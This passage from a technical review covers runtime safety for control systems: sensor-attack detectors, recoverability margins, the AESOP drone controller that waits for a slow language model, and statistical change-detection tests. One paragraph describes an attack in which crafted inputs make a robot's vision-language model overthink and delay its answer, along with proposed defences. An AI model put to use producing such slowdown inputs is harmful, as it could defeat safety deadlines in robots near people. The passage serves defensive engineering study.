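For example, a system that stays where it is without input might start with a state between 2.0 and 2.4 and have a target range of 0 to 1. At each step, a command can move the state by at most 0.5 and disturbances can move it by at most 0.05. After four steps, disturbances have widened the uncertainty from ±0.2 to ±0.4, so the middle of the range must land between 0.4 and 0.6 for the whole range to fit inside the target. This requires a move of 1.6 to 1.8, and four commands can move the state by up to 2.0, so the system is recoverable. If the initial uncertainty were ±0.35, it would grow to ±0.55 after four steps and no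 longer fit. After three steps it would be ±0.5, which just fits, but three commands could not move the state far enough.

The detector therefore needs a narrow estimate of the true state, and it can't assume the readings are correct. Zhang and colleagues trust a past estimate once it has left the window without an alarm. Xu and colleagues instead compute a range that must contain the true state. Their authenticator periodically reconstructs the range for a few steps earlier from recorded commands and readings. An error estimator carries that range forward to the present, and the range widens with every step until the next reconstruction. Lowering the threshold slows this widening because it limits how large an error can go undetected, so it can restore recoverability.

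If these calculations are correct, at least one safe recovery sequence exists whenever the detector raises an alarm. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The system follows a known linear model, and its disturbances and commands stay within known bounds.
- Sensors measure every state variable.
- Only the readings are corrupted, and the corruption affects as few sensors as the records allow.
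- The recovery controller can compute and carry out the sequence that the calculation shows to exist.

The last assumption matters because the calculation that limits the recovery's length sets the recovery commands to zero. The recovery controller must therefore ensure that its commands don't push the state out of the safe set during the recovery. K must also cover any steps between the alarm and the first recovery command. In the simulations, one step lasts 40 milliseconds, so a K of 3 allows 120 milliseconds.

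Xu and colleagues tested the detector on simulations of a platoon of four vehicles, a car keeping its lane and an aircraft's pitch. They compared it with a fixed-window detector and with CUSUM, a common test that accumulates evidence over the whole history. Each row of the table again covers 300 runs. A miss means the system had fewer than K recoverable steps left just before the alarm. The false alarm rates are averages over the three kinds of sensor error.

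| Simulated system | Misses: adjusted threshold | Misses: fixed window | Misses: CUSUM | False alarms: adjusted threshold | False alarms: fixed window | False alarms: CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 0 | 212 | 181 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 227 | 179 | 7.5% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| Aircraft pitch | 0 | 253 | 210 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.6% |

The zero-miss results are less surprising than they look, because the detector adjusts its threshold specifically to avoid misses. A miss also means only that recovery was no longer guaranteed, so some of the systems with misses might still have recovered. The lower false alarm rates in the first two simulations are stronger evidence, because alarming earlier could have caused many more false alarms. On the aircraft, the detector did raise slightly more false alarms than either baseline.

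A more direct test used a small car driving around a circular track at 0.3 metres per second while one of its motion sensors gave false readings. With the new detector, the alarm came early and the car returned to the middle of the track. With the fixed window, the car was still on the track when the alarm came, and so in the safe set, but it had already left the recoverable set. It ran off the track and hit an obstacle.

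The calculations are fast enough to run at every step. In the slowest simulation, checking recoverability took 4.3 of the 40 milliseconds available. The authenticator took 24.4 milliseconds, and it is allowed to take longer than a step because it runs in parallel.

### When the dynamics change instead of the readings

In a model mismatch, by contrast, the readings are correct and the model is wrong. The detector can therefore start from the latest measured state and needs no authenticator. But the deadline is harder to compute, because the reachable set depends on the new dynamics, which are unknown before the alarm.

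Some changes to the plant leave the deadline valid. Suppose the main actuator of the lost-input plant is limited to |u| ≤ 0.2. A deadline estimator that uses the healthy model and allows every command in this range gives three steps from x = 0.05. This deadline also covers a dead actuator, which is equivalent to a command of zero, and a jammed one, which is equivalent to a constant command within the range.

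The computed deadline doesn't account for a change in how fast the state grows. If the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the state can reach 0.70 after two steps and 1.23 after three. The true deadline is then two steps, so a detector that waits three can let the plant leave the safe set before the alarm.

Without a model of the changed system, a designer can still use a bound on how much the dynamics may change. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) gives a fast way to do this. The method computes the healthy system's reachable set at the design stage, when there is plenty of time. It then needs a bound on how far the range of commands has changed and a bound γ on how much the state's rate of change can differ from the healthy model. From these bounds it calculates how far to widen the healthy set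 in each state variable so that the set contains every state the changed system could reach.

The example is a 45-metre ship that speeds up from 5 to 7 metres per second while its rudder range shrinks from 25 to 20 degrees. The widened set contains the true set but also a large area that the ship cannot reach, because the widening must allow for the set both moving and growing. In systems where each state variable depends only on itself and those before it, the computation needed to find the distances grows only linearly with the number of variables.

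In the lost-input plant, a rise in the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.4 changes the next state by at most 0.2 anywhere in the safe set. If the estimator knows only this bound, it has to add a push of 0.2 at every step. The state could then reach 0.51 after one step and 1.06 after two, so the deadline is one step, compared with three under the healthy model and two under the exact new model. As with the leaking tank, the estimator must apply the bound all the time, even on a voyage where the ship's speed never changes.

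Another option is to forecast the deadline from data, as Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong do in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*. They fit a statistical forecasting model to past sensor readings, and the deadline is the time when the forecast first enters the unsafe region. A lookup table then gives the window length for that deadline. In a test on recorded car data, corrupted readings began at 10 seconds and the deadline was at 16. The fixed-window detector always raised its alarm at 17.5 seconds, whereas the variable-window detector could raise it before the deadline.

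This method needs no equations for the car. However, it forecasts a likely path rather than the worst-case path required for a guarantee, and it learns from data recorded before the dynamics changed. Akowuah and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated deadline can be wrong.

The recovery check has the same weakness as the deadline. It uses the model to predict the effect of the recovery commands, so the sequence it found may no longer work after the dynamics change. To handle a model mismatch, the designer also has to compute the recoverable set for the changed system.

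### Missed deadlines and false alarms near the boundary

A missed deadline ends the guarantee, but it doesn't mean that an accident will follow. The deadline is calculated for the worst commands and disturbances, which rarely occur together. But a detector that has missed its deadline may never detect the mismatch, and then the backup controller never starts. Even the 6 per cent miss rate in Zhang and colleagues' simulations is far too high to ignore in a safety proof.

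Combining the two approaches can restore the guarantee. If T samples are always enough to detect a mismatch and the response takes r further steps, the system may operate only in states whose deadline is at least T − 1 + r steps away. This is the reserve condition again, so the adaptive window still requires a margin, though it can make the margin smaller. In the lost-input plant, a detector that always takes seven steps confines the state to |x| ≤ 0.10, while one that can decide within three steps when it has to allows |x| ≤ 0.47.

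For tests with random delays, *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives a formula for how many readings a test needs to keep the chance of a miss below a chosen level. The number rises with the alarm threshold. If that many readings fit within the deadline, the chance of missing the deadline is no greater than the chosen level.

A timer can serve as a backstop for the detector. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a design that resets the controller after a fixed time even if the detector has raised no alarm. Resetting the software can't repair a broken actuator, so for a model mismatch the timer would have to start the backup controller instead, before the shortest deadline.

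Very close to the boundary, the deadline can shrink to zero. The detector then has no time to gather evidence, and the system can keep its guarantee only by switching to the backup at once, as SOTER's decision module does. An alarm at this point may be false in the sense that the model is still correct, but the switch is necessary anyway because the system has operated so close to danger that it has no margin left.

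That tradeoff is reasonable if the backup is gentle and the system rarely comes near the boundary. The backup then moves the system away from the boundary, which lengthens the deadline and lets the nominal controller take over again, as it did in the SOTER drone tests.

The false alarm rate rises quickly when the system normally operates near the boundary. Xu and colleagues measured this on the platoon by narrowing the range of distances the vehicles had to return to and by increasing the disturbance. The table gives these rates.

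| Disturbance bound | Target distance 0.4 to 1.2 | Target distance 0.6 to 1.2 | Target distance 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 10.6% |
| 0.002 | 0.6% | 6.9% | 23.1% |
| 0.004 | 18.1% | 35.6% | 53.1% |

Even the low false-alarm rates are higher than they seem. The simulated controllers run 25 times a second, so if the rate counts individual steps, the 7.5 per cent measured in lane keeping means almost two false alarms a second. They probably come in clusters, because successive windows share most of their readings, but a car that switched to its recovery controller that often would still spend much of its time in a mode meant for emergencies. If the backup stops the machine or lands the aircraft, even one false alarm per trip may be too many. In that case the designer has to give normal operation more room, reduce the disturbance or install better sensors.

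## A drone that waits for a slow language model: AESOP

In the designs so far, the backup is ready to act within a few steps of the alarm, but a large language model can take seconds to choose a response. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in three seconds, and by then it may be too far from the places where it could land safely. AESOP, designed in 2024 by researchers at Stanford University and NVIDIA, controls the drone's flight while it waits for the model, so that the drone can still carry out whichever response the model chooses. It builds on fallback-safe predictive control, an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

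### Always keeping a way out

At every step, a model predictive controller uses a model to find the best sequence of commands over a fixed number of future steps, within limits on states and commands. It applies only the first command, then plans again from the next measured state.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, apply this to machines that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. In rain or an unfamiliar city, the network's estimate of a drone's position can be wrong by any amount. Other measurements, such as tilt and speed, remain reliable. A recovery region is a set of states in which the machine can stay indefinitely using only the reliable measurements. For example, a drone that has landed in a field can stay there without knowing its position.

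At every step, the controller computes a nominal plan and a fallback plan, which must meet two conditions:

- Under the fallback plan, the reachable set stays in the safe set and ends in a recovery region, for every allowed disturbance and every position error within a stated bound.
- Both plans start with the same command.

Because the plans share that command, the drone can apply it and still choose either plan at the next step. If the alarm comes then, the controller follows the rest of the fallback plan, which doesn't need the camera. If no alarm comes, the rest of that plan is still a valid fallback, so the controller can always find a new one.

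The need for a fallback changes how the drone flies even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, the drone has to cross a road and may land on either side but not on the road. It keeps a plan to land on the near side, slows down, and crosses only when it has a plan to land on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its camera failed crash-landed on the road.

The safety theorem requires the position error to stay within its bound at every step before the alarm, so the monitor must raise the alarm at the first faulty step. If it is one step late, the controller has already planned from an estimate that may be metres off, and the fallback plan may start from the wrong place. The margin covers the fallback manoeuvre but not any delay in detecting the fault.

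Sinha and colleagues meet this condition with a stated probability. They record runs in which the camera system fails, compute an anomaly score at the first faulty step of each run, and set the alarm threshold low enough to catch nearly all of these faults. With n recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, the chance of missing a fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), provided conditions in use match those in the recordings. Keeping this bound to 5 per cent requires at least 20 recorded faults, and keeping it to 0.1 per cent requires at least 1,000.

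They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing in changing weather, using 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it. With the risk set at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure.

### A fast alarm and a slow choice

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, in which the sensors work but the controller's limits don't cover the hazard. A drone's camera may show that the landing pad is on fire, but the drone could still land there without breaking any limit on its position or speed, so its controller would not turn it away. Engineers cannot list every such scene in advance, but a language model can often assess an unfamiliar one. AESOP therefore uses a fast detector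 to flag unusual scenes and a slow language model to choose the response.

The fast detector turns the camera image into short descriptions, such as "drone on the red box". An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector compares this list with those stored from earlier flights and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. In most of the tests, the alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from normal data, so about one normal observation in twenty exceeds it.

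After an alarm, the language model receives a description of the scene and a list of the available recovery regions. It either classifies the anomaly as harmless or chooses the region the drone should go to. AESOP assumes the model responds within K steps.

### Plans that share their first K commands

At each step, AESOP plans one nominal trajectory, numbered 0, and one recovery trajectory for each region i in a set Y of candidate regions. With f for the drone's equations of motion and R_i for region i, it minimises the cost of the nominal trajectory, subject to:

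- x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k), with every trajectory starting from the current state;
- every planned state in the safe set and every command within the actuators' limits;
- x^i_{T+1} in R_i for every i in Y, so that each recovery trajectory ends in its own region;
- u^i_0 = u^0_0 for every i in Y;
- u^i_k = u^j_k for k = 0, …, K − 1 and all i, j in Y.

The fourth condition, taken from the earlier method, allows the drone to continue normally for one more step without losing its fallbacks. The last condition reserves time for the language model by requiring all the recovery plans to be identical for the first K steps, so the drone can start to recover before it knows which region it is going to.

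After K steps, the drone must be in a state from which it can still reach every region in Y in the time left. In terms of the reserve condition, it must be in the recoverable set of every option at once. The reserve condition assumes that the nominal controller continues until the switch, but AESOP changes how the drone flies as soon as the alarm sounds. K therefore covers only the time needed to choose a response, and the margin assumes that the fast detector works within one step.

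The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Before any alarm, the controller chooses a set Y for which the problem has a solution and applies the first command of the nominal plan.
2. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the controller fixes Y and sends the query to the language model.
3. After k steps of waiting, the controller solves the problem again with K − k shared commands and a horizon of T − k steps.
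4. If the model chooses a region, the controller drops the other options and flies there. If the model judges the anomaly harmless, the controller returns to the first step.

During the wait, the optimization still includes the nominal trajectory, so the drone keeps moving towards its goal as far as the recovery plans allow. The shrinking horizon prevents the drone from putting off the recovery indefinitely.

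### Why the drone slows down

Suppose a drone flies over landing zone A at 4 metres per second, heading for zone B, 8 metres further on. It can speed up or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. An alarm sounds, and the drone must be hovering over one of the two zones within four seconds. The language model takes 1.5 of those seconds to choose the zone.

If the drone keeps its speed while it waits, it is 6 metres past A when the answer arrives. To go back to A, it would first have to stop, which takes one second and 2 more metres. In the remaining 1.5 seconds, it could cover only 2.25 of the 8 metres back. If instead it brakes as soon as the alarm sounds, it stops 2 metres past A and hovers until the answer arrives. It can then travel up to 6.25 metres in the 2.5 seconds left, which is enough to reach either zone.

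In this example, the drone can wait for the model's answer for at most two of the four seconds. From a given position and speed v, the places where the drone can come to rest within τ seconds span 2τ² − v²/8 metres. This span is smaller for a faster drone, and even for a hovering one it takes two seconds to reach the 8 metres between A and B. To wait the full two seconds, the drone has to brake gently and be hovering exactly halfway between the zones when the answer comes. If the model needs any longer, the controller has to give up one of the zones.

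### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Suppose the planning problem has a solution at the start for at least one recovery region, and the language model always answers within K steps. Theorem 1 then guarantees that:

- the state and the commands stay within their limits at all times;
- at least one recovery region is always available;
- if the model chooses region i after an alarm at time t_a, the drone is in that region from time t_a + T + 1 onwards.

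The proof relies on the drone being able to stay in each recovery region indefinitely. Before an alarm, the controller can reuse the rest of the last recovery plan and add a command that keeps the drone in the region. After an alarm, the number of shared commands and the horizon both shrink by one at every step, so the rest of each old plan still meets all the conditions. Every option in Y therefore remains available until the language model answers.

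The theorem guarantees only one region before an alarm because the old plans to two regions share only K − 1 commands after one step, while the new problem requires K. A single region has no other plan to match. If only one region is left when the alarm sounds, the language model can choose only between that region and carrying on. According to the printed proof, every option remains when the model judges an anomaly harmless, but the requirement of K shared commands then starts again, so the argument again guarantees only one region. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that several simple recovery regions stayed available throughout.

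### Five hundred simulated alarms

Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on a simulated 1-kilogram quadrotor that flew towards a goal at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction. It could land in two fields, on a rooftop or in a car park. The controller worked in steps of 0.1 seconds with a horizon of 4 seconds, and K was 1.5 seconds. In each of 500 runs, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between one and four seconds into the flight. Three planners used the same alarm and the same language model:

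| Planner | Keeps recovery plans before the alarm | Reserves time for the answer | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | yes | yes | 100% |
| Fallback-safe control | yes | no | 23% |
| Simple predictive control | no | no | 15% |

The fallback-safe planner did little better than the simple one because it continued normal flight until the language model answered. In one run, it had plans for the two fields when the query went out. By the time the model chose a field, the planner had switched to plans for the rooftop and the car park. The drone could no longer reach a field in time and crash-landed on unsafe ground.

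AESOP's perfect score is less informative because the simulation assumed that the answer always came within K. Sinha and colleagues note that the drone then reaches the chosen region by design. The other planners' low scores also depend on the four-second horizon. A quadrotor can hover and turn back, so with more time it might have recovered in some of the failed runs.

These figures measure whether the drone reached the region the model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5 with reasoning, the rates were 82 and 28 per cent.

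### Measured waiting times

Sinha and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor that had to land on a red box among clutter. Its alternatives were a blue box and a holding zone where it could hover. When another drone occupied the red box, the model chose the blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it chose the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm. The drone slowed down, then sped up again after the model classified the keyboard as harmless, and landed on the red box.

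The table lists the measured or assumed times and how far a drone would fly in each at 2.5 metres per second, its average speed in an earlier simulation.

| Time for | Seconds | Distance at 2.5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detector, mean | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| K in the simulation | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning, mean | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| K in the hardware tests | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, mean | 18.9 | 47 |

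The simulated K came from a response time that another research group reported for GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. It is less than half the average time GPT-3.5 needed in the hardware tests, so a drone that reserved only 1.5 seconds would usually have run out of shared commands before the answer came.

On the real drone, K was 4.3 seconds, or 86 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the horizon was 10 seconds. GPT-4 takes nearly twice the horizon to answer on average, so the drone could not have used it under this guarantee, whatever margin it kept. To use GPT-4, the drone would need a much longer horizon, and it would have to hover or fly slowly for about 20 seconds after every alarm, including false ones.

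### When an answer is later than K

For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K to the time within which 95 per cent of the answers arrived. The theorem holds only if K is a true upper limit on the delay, but about 25 of the 500 answers took longer. No answer during the flights took longer than K. If one answer in twenty is late and the delays are independent, the chance of at least one late answer in ten alarms is 40 per cent.

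Setting K to the longest of the 500 response times would reduce the chance of a late answer to about 1 in 500, provided the network and the model's servers perform as they did during sampling. However, a few answers took far longer than the rest, so this K would be much longer and the drone would have to fly more cautiously.

The algorithm has no rule for a late answer, which Sinha and colleagues leave to future work. Because all the options are still available at step K, a timer could make the controller go to a default region, such as the holding zone, if no answer has arrived by then. The state would stay within its limits, but the default region might be the one that is on fire.

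### When the alarm is late or the drone has changed

Theorem 1 guarantees a recovery only after the fast detector raises an alarm. Sinha and colleagues tested the detector on simulated driving scenes, such as a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. Given perfect scene descriptions, it caught 95 per cent of the anomalies with Mistral, the larger embedding model, and 69 per cent with MPNet, the small model that the drone carried. With Mistral, it also raised false alarms on 5 per cent of the normal images. When the descriptions came from the real object detector, which often misread the simulated images, overall accuracy with Mistral fell to about 70 per cent. On the drone, they set the anomaly detector's threshold to catch at least 90 per cent of the anomalies in a calibration set.

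The controller renews the recovery plans at every step whether or not there is an alarm, so they remain available after a missed anomaly, but the drone may never use them. A late alarm can also leave the drone too close to the hazard. The safe set is based only on limits that engineers wrote down in advance, so if a crane appears on the route, the shared part of the recovery plans may lead into it.

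The equations of motion contain no disturbance, and the proof holds only if the next state is exactly as planned. The real drone departed from its plan when extra lift near a surface, which the model left out, and gaps in the position tracking made it jump upwards before landing on the blue box. Replanning from the measured state at every step corrects small errors in practice, but the proof does not cover them. In the 2023 simulations, wind could carry an uncontrolled drone sideways at about 0.33 metres per second, or 1.4 metres in 4.3 seconds.

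AESOP therefore handles a mismatch in the surroundings, such as a landing pad that is no longer clear, but only if the drone itself behaves as modelled. If a motor fails, the recovery plans use the wrong equations, as Xu and colleagues' recovery sequences do after a change in the dynamics. To cover motor failure, a designer would have to compute the damaged drone's reachable sets over the shared K steps, as the 2023 method does for wind and position errors.

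### Asking the model before the alarm

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, shorten the wait by asking the models the slow questions during normal flight. Their system, FORTRESS, asks a model that can read images for possible landing places and another model for the kinds of danger to expect, such as high temperature or people nearby, then stores the answers. After an alarm, it only has to check the surroundings quickly and find a path to one of the stored places.

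On a real drone, FORTRESS took 5.8 seconds on average to find landing places and between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds to list dangers, depending on the model, but these delays no longer count towards the response delay. The safety check after the alarm took 0.011 seconds and the path planner took 1.28 seconds, compared with the 4.3 seconds that AESOP reserved on its drone. In simulation, FORTRESS planned safe fallbacks more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not steer around dangerous places on its way to a recovery region.

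The stored answers can become outdated, for instance if a fire breaks out on a roof that was safe a minute ago. The quick check therefore compares descriptions of the current surroundings with the listed dangers. In data from a walking robot on a building site, the best version of this check recognised 82 per cent of the unsafe scenes. FORTRESS also plans from wherever the drone is when the alarm comes. Unlike AESOP, it does not restrict normal flight to guarantee that a path exists, and the drone still needs a margin for the 1.28 seconds the planner takes.

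### Newer models and longer waits

Newer models don't necessarily answer faster. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapted AESOP's alarm and the slower decision that follows it to a small research vessel. After an alarm, a model picks one of several short routes already checked to stay on water, or tells the vessel to hold its position until a human operator takes over. They tested the models on 40 harbour scenes with divers' flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs.

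GPT-5 at its most thorough setting took 59 seconds per answer and scored 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the scene. GPT-4.1 took under 6 seconds and scored 0.83, a difference well within the uncertainty of the test. Another GPT-5 setting scored both models. At one knot, the vessel covers about 30 metres in 59 seconds and 3 metres in 6 seconds, so the slower model needs ten times the room for little or no measured gain.

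Choosing a route was harder than describing the scene. The best model took 16 seconds and picked a route that human raters accepted in 68 per cent of the scenes. The raters accepted holding position, which some vessels could do while waiting for the answer, in only 45 per cent.

An attacker may also be able to lengthen the wait. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes inputs that make a robot's model produce far more text than usual before it answers. A value of K measured on ordinary queries then no longer limits the wait. The proposed defences include a hard time limit, after which the robot stops the answer early or switches to a smaller model. The robot can often recognise a slow answer from its first words, so it may be able to switch before the limit. A hard limit lets the designer set K in advance, but the answer may be worse.

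Some newer systems let a large model steer the machine directly. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that such driving models take 0.49 to 4.1 seconds per call, compared with 63 to 85 milliseconds for conventional driving software. In the paper's simulations, a car repeated its last command when its model missed a deadline. With one model the car kept driving and crashed, and with another it never moved.

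*Steins;Gate Drive*, a 2026 driving design, keeps its language model out of the fast control loop. The model forecasts the next stretch of road, and a fast supervisor checks at every step whether the forecast still holds. If it doesn't, the supervisor issues a simple calculated fallback command within one step and requests a new forecast. The car thus has a response ready while the model computes the new forecast, but the supervisor can react only to conditions it is designed to check.

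AESOP's drone may switch repeatedly between normal flight and recovery, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers have hardly analysed whether a system stays stable when a language model triggers its changes of mode. AESOP's theorem guarantees that the drone stays within its limits through any number of alarms, provided that every answer arrives in time. But if harmless objects keep setting off the detector, the drone will slow down each time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever reach its goal.

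## Statistical tests whose delay is random

If measurement noise has no fixed limit, a test for model mismatch takes a random time to raise an alarm, just as AESOP's language model takes a random time to answer. Statisticians have worked on such tests since the 1920s, at first for quality control in factories. The classical theory gives the shortest average delay any test can achieve, but sizing a margin requires the probability that the delay exceeds a given limit. Recent papers provide bounds on that probability.

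### The CUSUM test, step by step

A monitor receives readings one at a time. Until some unknown moment they follow one probability distribution, f₀, and afterwards another, f₁. Quickest change detection is the problem of raising an alarm as soon as possible after that moment while rarely raising one before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. The chart ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which instead adds up the evidence over time.

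The evidence in a reading x is log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). It is positive if the reading is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. CUSUM keeps a running total,

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n))), with W₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

Suppose a monitor measures the current drawn by a motor. In suitable units, healthy readings are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a motor failure raises the mean to 1. The evidence from a reading x then simplifies to x − 0.5. In this table, the motor fails just before the fifth reading.

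| Reading | Motor | Measured x | Evidence x − 0.5 | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | healthy | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | healthy | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | healthy | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | failed | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | failed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | failed | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | failed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

Each reading from the failed motor adds 0.5 to the total on average, and each healthy reading subtracts 0.5 until the total reaches zero. Without this floor, a long healthy run would push the total far below zero, and readings after a real failure would have to make up the difference before they could trigger an alarm.

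### False alarms against delay

A low threshold gives quick alarms but many false ones. Let γ be the average number of readings before a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a simple rule for CUSUM: a threshold of b = log γ guarantees an average of at least γ. They also state the classical limit on speed. For large γ, no test can have a smaller worst-case expected delay than about

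log γ / D,

where D is the average of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) over readings taken after the change. D measures how much information each reading carries about the change, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀. The worst case here refers to the moment of the change, and the average is over the noise. The formula fits the way CUSUM works, because the total has to climb to log γ and rises by D per reading. Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the smallest possible worst-case average when its threshold gives exactly the required γ.

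If the change shifts the average of Gaussian readings by Δ standard deviations, then D = Δ²/2. For the motor, D is 0.5, so with γ = 10,000 the expected delay is 9.2/0.5, or about 18 readings. This is only the leading term for large γ. By a standard approximation, setting the threshold at log γ gives the motor an average of one false alarm in about 64,000 readings, far fewer than the one in 10,000 allowed. Lowering the threshold from 9.2 to about 7.4 raises the rate to one in 10,000 and shortens the average delay to about 15 readings. Designers usually find such thresholds by simulation.

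By comparison, a control chart with the same γ raises an alarm when a single reading exceeds 3.7. About one in 300 readings from the failed motor exceeds this threshold.

With γ set to 10,000, a monitor that takes ten readings a second can average one false alarm every 17 minutes. Reducing that to one a year requires raising γ to about 315 million, but the expected delay only doubles, to 39 readings, because it grows with the logarithm of γ.

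Small changes take many more readings to detect. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives about 1,800 readings at γ = 10,000. In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shiryaev's test needs about 500 readings to detect a shift of this size. The test assumes a known probability that the change happens at each step, and it raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. Their threshold of 0.8 allows up to a 20 per cent chance that the alarm is false.

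With γ = 10,000, the average delay meets the seven-step limit of the lost-input example only if 9.2/D ≤ 7, which requires a shift of at least about 1.6 standard deviations.

### Why a good average can still be unsafe

The simplest random delay occurs when each reading has the same independent chance, 1 − q, of raising the alarm. The probability that the mismatch is still undetected after n steps is then qⁿ, and the average delay is 1/(1 − q) steps. The control chart's delay follows this distribution after a sudden shift.

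During the delay, the state of the lost-input plant grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so a delay of n steps multiplies it by 1.2ⁿ. Averaged over the random delay, the growth factor is

1.2·(1 − q)/(1 − 1.2q), as long as 1.2q < 1.

The last column of the table applies this average to a plant that starts at 0.05 with the worst disturbance throughout. The safe set ends at 1.

| q | Average delay (steps) | Chance of missing the seven-step limit | Average growth factor | Expected excursion |
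|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8% | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 8% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 21% | 6 | 1.55 |
| 5/6 | 6 | 28% | infinite | infinite |

The test in the last row has an average delay of six steps, within the limit of seven, but its delay exceeds the limit in more than a quarter of cases. Its expected excursion is infinite because each additional step of delay makes long delays rarer by a factor of 5/6 but increases the excursion by a factor of 6/5. A real machine would crash long before its excursion became infinite, so the infinite value means only that rare, very long delays dominate the average.

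The expected excursion is finite only if q < 1/g, where g is the growth factor per step. This means the average delay must be below g/(g − 1) steps, which is 6 steps at 20 per cent growth per step, 11 at 10 per cent and 21 at 5 per cent.

### Bounding the probability of a late alarm

Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Low Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon*, state the problem in terms of probabilities instead of averages. Over a period of T readings, the chance of any false alarm must be at most δ_F. The latency is the smallest number of readings ℓ for which the chance that the alarm comes more than ℓ readings after the change is at most δ_D, whenever the change happens, provided that at least ℓ readings remain. They wrote it for learning programs that repeatedly choose between options whose rewards can change, but a safety margin needs the same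 kind of bound.

CUSUM with a constant threshold fails the first requirement over long periods. With γ = 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 readings is about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the period grows. Huang and Veeravalli therefore raise the threshold with the number of readings n:

β(n) = log(ζ(r)·n^r/δ_F), with r > 1 and ζ(r) = 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + …

For r = 2 and δ_F = 1 per cent, the threshold is 5.1 at the first reading, 14.3 at the hundredth and 23.5 at the ten-thousandth. The designer doesn't need to choose T in advance.

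The false-alarm proof uses the fact that, while the system is healthy, the product of the ratios f₁(x)/f₀(x) from any starting reading behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c. The rising threshold gives each starting reading j a share of δ_F proportional to 1/j^r. The shares add up to δ_F, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_F.

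For late alarms, Huang and Veeravalli use the fact that W is never smaller than the evidence gathered since the change. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, then limits the chance that this evidence is still below the threshold. For a Gaussian shift of Δ standard deviations and any θ between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

P(no alarm within n readings) ≤ exp(θ·β(T) − n·θ(1 − θ)·Δ²/2).

Each further reading reduces the bound by the same factor, as in qⁿ, but the bound starts from a large value because the evidence first has to reach the threshold. Choosing the best θ gives

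ℓ ≤ (2/Δ²)·(√L + √(L + β(T)))², with L = log(1/δ_D).

For a shift of one standard deviation, T = 10,000 and both probabilities at 1 per cent, the latency is at most about 111 readings. Reducing this bound to seven readings requires a shift of about 4 standard deviations, whereas a shift of 1.6 is enough for an average delay of seven. For the one-standard-deviation shift, lowering δ_D, the chance of a late alarm, to 0.1 per cent raises the bound only to about 133 readings.

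The true latency may be shorter. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, also derive a lower limit on the latency of any test, which is about 14 readings in this example. The formula holds only for very large T, and their simulations suggest that the limit is well below what a test can achieve.

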